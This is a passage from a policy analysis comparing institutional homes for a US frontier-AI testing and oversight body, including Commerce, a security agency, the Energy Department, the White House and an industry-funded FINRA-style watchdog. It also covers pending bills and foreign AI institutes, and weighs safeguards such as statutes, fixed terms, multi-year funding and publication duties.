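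Two stronger bills appeared in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would also rely on private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, so it comes closest to the government testing that the Institute for Security and Technology had suggested. It would also let the US centre require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", but most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

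Commerce also exists to promote American business, so these bills would recreate a milder form of the Atomic Energy Commission's double role. None of the sponsors has proposed moving the work out of the department to avoid this.

### A security or intelligence agency

The best argument for a security agency comes from critics of an industry-run body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that tests of advanced AI will soon produce national security secrets, which financial inspections never do. An organisation with early access to every company's models would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An agency such as the NSA already has the cleared staff and protected networks that the work requires. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so between them they know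 both of the main candidates from experience.

The usual objection is that such an agency would classify too much. It may also be slow to publicise a model's flaws if it wants to use the model itself. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump's June order tells CISA to help agencies obtain cybersecurity tools, possibly including frontier models.

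Nguyen and colleagues would keep access to security expertise without putting the evaluators under a security agency. A small cleared group inside the intelligence agencies would tell the evaluators about current threats but would not write the tests. The proposal would also set three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this must happen before the first secret finding, because "national-security designations expand when left undefined".

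### The Energy Department and its laboratories

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a new programme at the Energy Department to test the most advanced AI systems. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit these systems for testing, and a developer that released one without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would use the results to recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators argued that Congress and the public needed better information about the risks.

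The Department of Energy's laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, and they have classified supercomputers and scientists who can tell whether a model's advice on weapons would work. NIST has to rely on others for that expertise. The department is also large enough to pay for testing without a new agency.

But the Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's development work, and it now also promotes AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI, which NIST joined in August (NIST, 2026). A testing programme there would compete for money and computing time with a project the president cares about more, as reactor safety research once competed with the breeder reactor.

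The 1974 law that split up the Atomic Energy Commission lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission order research from laboratories it doesn't own. If Congress passed a similar clause for an AI testing body, that body could use Los Alamos and Livermore without belonging to the Energy Department. This weakens the case for making Energy the parent agency, since the main reason to choose it is the laboratories' expertise.

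### The head of government's office

The main advantage of housing the research at the centre of government is speed. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, within two months of its launch, had given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. By contrast, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors expect most of its rules to take 18 months after the bill passes. An office close to the president can also settle disputes between departments, and White House officials gave this as their reason for bringing the US centre's leaders closer to them.

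However, no new statute backs the deadline, and the officials who set it can drop it. They can also keep the results from everyone outside government. Supporters can reply that practice often comes before law, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. That reply supports starting the testing at the centre of government, but it does little to support keeping it there, because a new president or prime minister could end it just as freely.

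### An independent or industry-funded body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). SiliconANGLE describes FINRA as a non-profit that oversees American brokers with money from the firms it regulates, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Companies would supply most of the AI body's computers and technical staff.

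According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release for tests of deception and of dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Independent members would hold a majority on the watchdog's board. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), Hassabis also wanted the watchdog to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

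The proposal appeals because companies have the money and experts that governments lack, and Hassabis thought the body could open within months. A week later, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the idea had gained support. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs before they carry passengers. He wanted a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would not need the companies' consent, but Congress would have to create it.

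The two differ less than they appear to. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires nearly all of them to join it. Without a similar law, the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would depend on how far the administration could stretch its existing powers.

Nguyen and colleagues accept the form of the proposed industry body but criticise its funding. They compare the funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An independent majority on the board does not fully solve this, because independent members can acquire interests in the industry over time. Foreign governments may also refuse to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards.

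They propose dividing the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, and companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Public-interest organisations would run the evaluations, such as the research institute RAND paired with a civil liberties group. Companies would have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

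That last condition matters for collateral risk. An industry-funded AI body would have no parent department for a president to abolish, but very few companies would fund it, whereas FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms. If five AI companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its budget. A dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic could cause that.

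### The bills compared

The table draws on the bills, the sponsors' summary and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. A dash means that these give no detail.

| | Obernolte's bill | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Commerce, inside NIST | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Energy |
| Statutory basis | For the US centre, under a new name | For a new Under Secretary | For a new regulator | For a regulator, with powers for the US centre | For a testing programme, for seven years |
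| Money | $20m a year authorised, 2027–2032 | No sum in the sponsors' summary | – | – | – |
| Powers | Evaluation and research | Rules, licences for verifiers, emergency suspension of models | Approval before release | Government testing, safety standards, power to block release | Compulsory testing, and fines for release without it |
| Who appoints the head | Commerce Secretary, through NIST's head | Commerce Secretary, without a Senate vote | – | – | No separate head; the Energy Secretary runs it |
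| Duty to publish | A study for two committees of Congress | Developers publish safety plans and redacted audits | – | – | Recommendations to Congress |
| Status | Through committee in June | In committee since July; Trahan has since revised it | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft | In committee since 2025 |

Unless a law provides otherwise, the official who appoints the head of an office can also dismiss that person. So under both bills that name an appointing official, Lutnick or a successor could have removed Burns or Fall just as easily.

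The prospects of all five changed with the November elections. A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on one of their AI bills. The two have written several together, so it may not have been the Energy bill.

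The FRONTIER Act began with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised version, which, unlike the original, leaves stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, with one Republican backer, is therefore the only one of the three regulatory bills with support from both parties. But Democrats will control Congress from January. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, published six principles for AI legislation in October. Her proposals include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

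### How other governments arranged it

The European Union made supervision a legal duty but left the office's structure flexible. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside its digital policy department. The AI Act, adopted later that year, made the Commission responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose models and let it demand documents, test models and fine companies. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission could rename or reorganise the office but would still have to supervise developers. The office is not independent, because its staff work for an institution that also promotes AI in Europe and negotiates trade with the United States.

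Several other governments placed their institutes with research or technical bodies. Japan opened its institute in 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and about ten ministries and agencies helped steer it. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute, and South Korea placed its institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Canada kept its institute in the innovation ministry, with C$50 million over five years, but had CIFAR, a research charity, run much of the outside research.

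A host of this kind already has researchers, laboratories and its own pay rules, and a cabinet reshuffle is less likely to disturb it. But hosted institutes usually cannot compel companies to cooperate, and they depend on ministries for money. South Korea has gone furthest towards giving its institute a legal basis. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, authorises the science minister to operate a safety institute but does not require it.

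### What each safeguard blocks

A founding statute stops an official from abolishing a programme by announcement, and it can fix duties that a minister could otherwise rewrite. Congress can still refuse to fund the programme, as it did with the Bureau of Mines, and the director's post can stay empty. Obernolte's bill sets a three-month deadline for filling the post, starting from the day the bill becomes law. The deadline therefore covers the first director but not a later vacancy like the one that opened in July 2026.

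Precise duties are harder to evade, but they can become outdated. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

A fixed term makes it harder to dismiss a director for an unwelcome finding, but it cannot make a director stay or stop a government from giving the work to someone else. The head of the FAA has a five-year term by law, but Michael Whitaker resigned after about fifteen months, on the day Trump took office in 2025.

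Multi-year money protects a programme from a single bad budget and lets it offer researchers longer contracts. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance to shield it from political pressure. But in July 2025 it took back about $1.1 billion it had already granted, and the corporation began to close the next month. An administration may also fail to spend what Congress provides, as happened with NSF grants.

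Having several sponsoring agencies makes it less likely that trouble at one of them will end a programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three departments each pay a third of the budget and each has a 5% chance of upheaval in a given year. The chance that all three fail together is 0.05^3, or about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. Compared with having a single sponsor, the programme is less likely to end but more likely to lose part of its funding. The calculation assumes that upheavals are independent, but a government-wide hiring freeze would affect all three departments at once. Shared programmes can also suffer because no sponsor regards them as its own.

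An agency with a legal duty to publish cannot stop publishing without breaking the law, and outsiders can try to enforce that duty in court. Since 1990, Congress has required a national assessment of climate change at least every four years. When the Bush administration missed its deadline, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce the assessment. The duty does not guarantee a good report or a government willing to produce one. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the several hundred volunteers writing the next assessment, although the law remained in force.

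Officials can also comply with such a duty by publishing summaries and classifying the important findings. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by placing the main publication duties on developers, who would have to release a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks. A White House official could not stop those reports by instructing Commerce, though companies could still redact them to protect national security or trade secrets.
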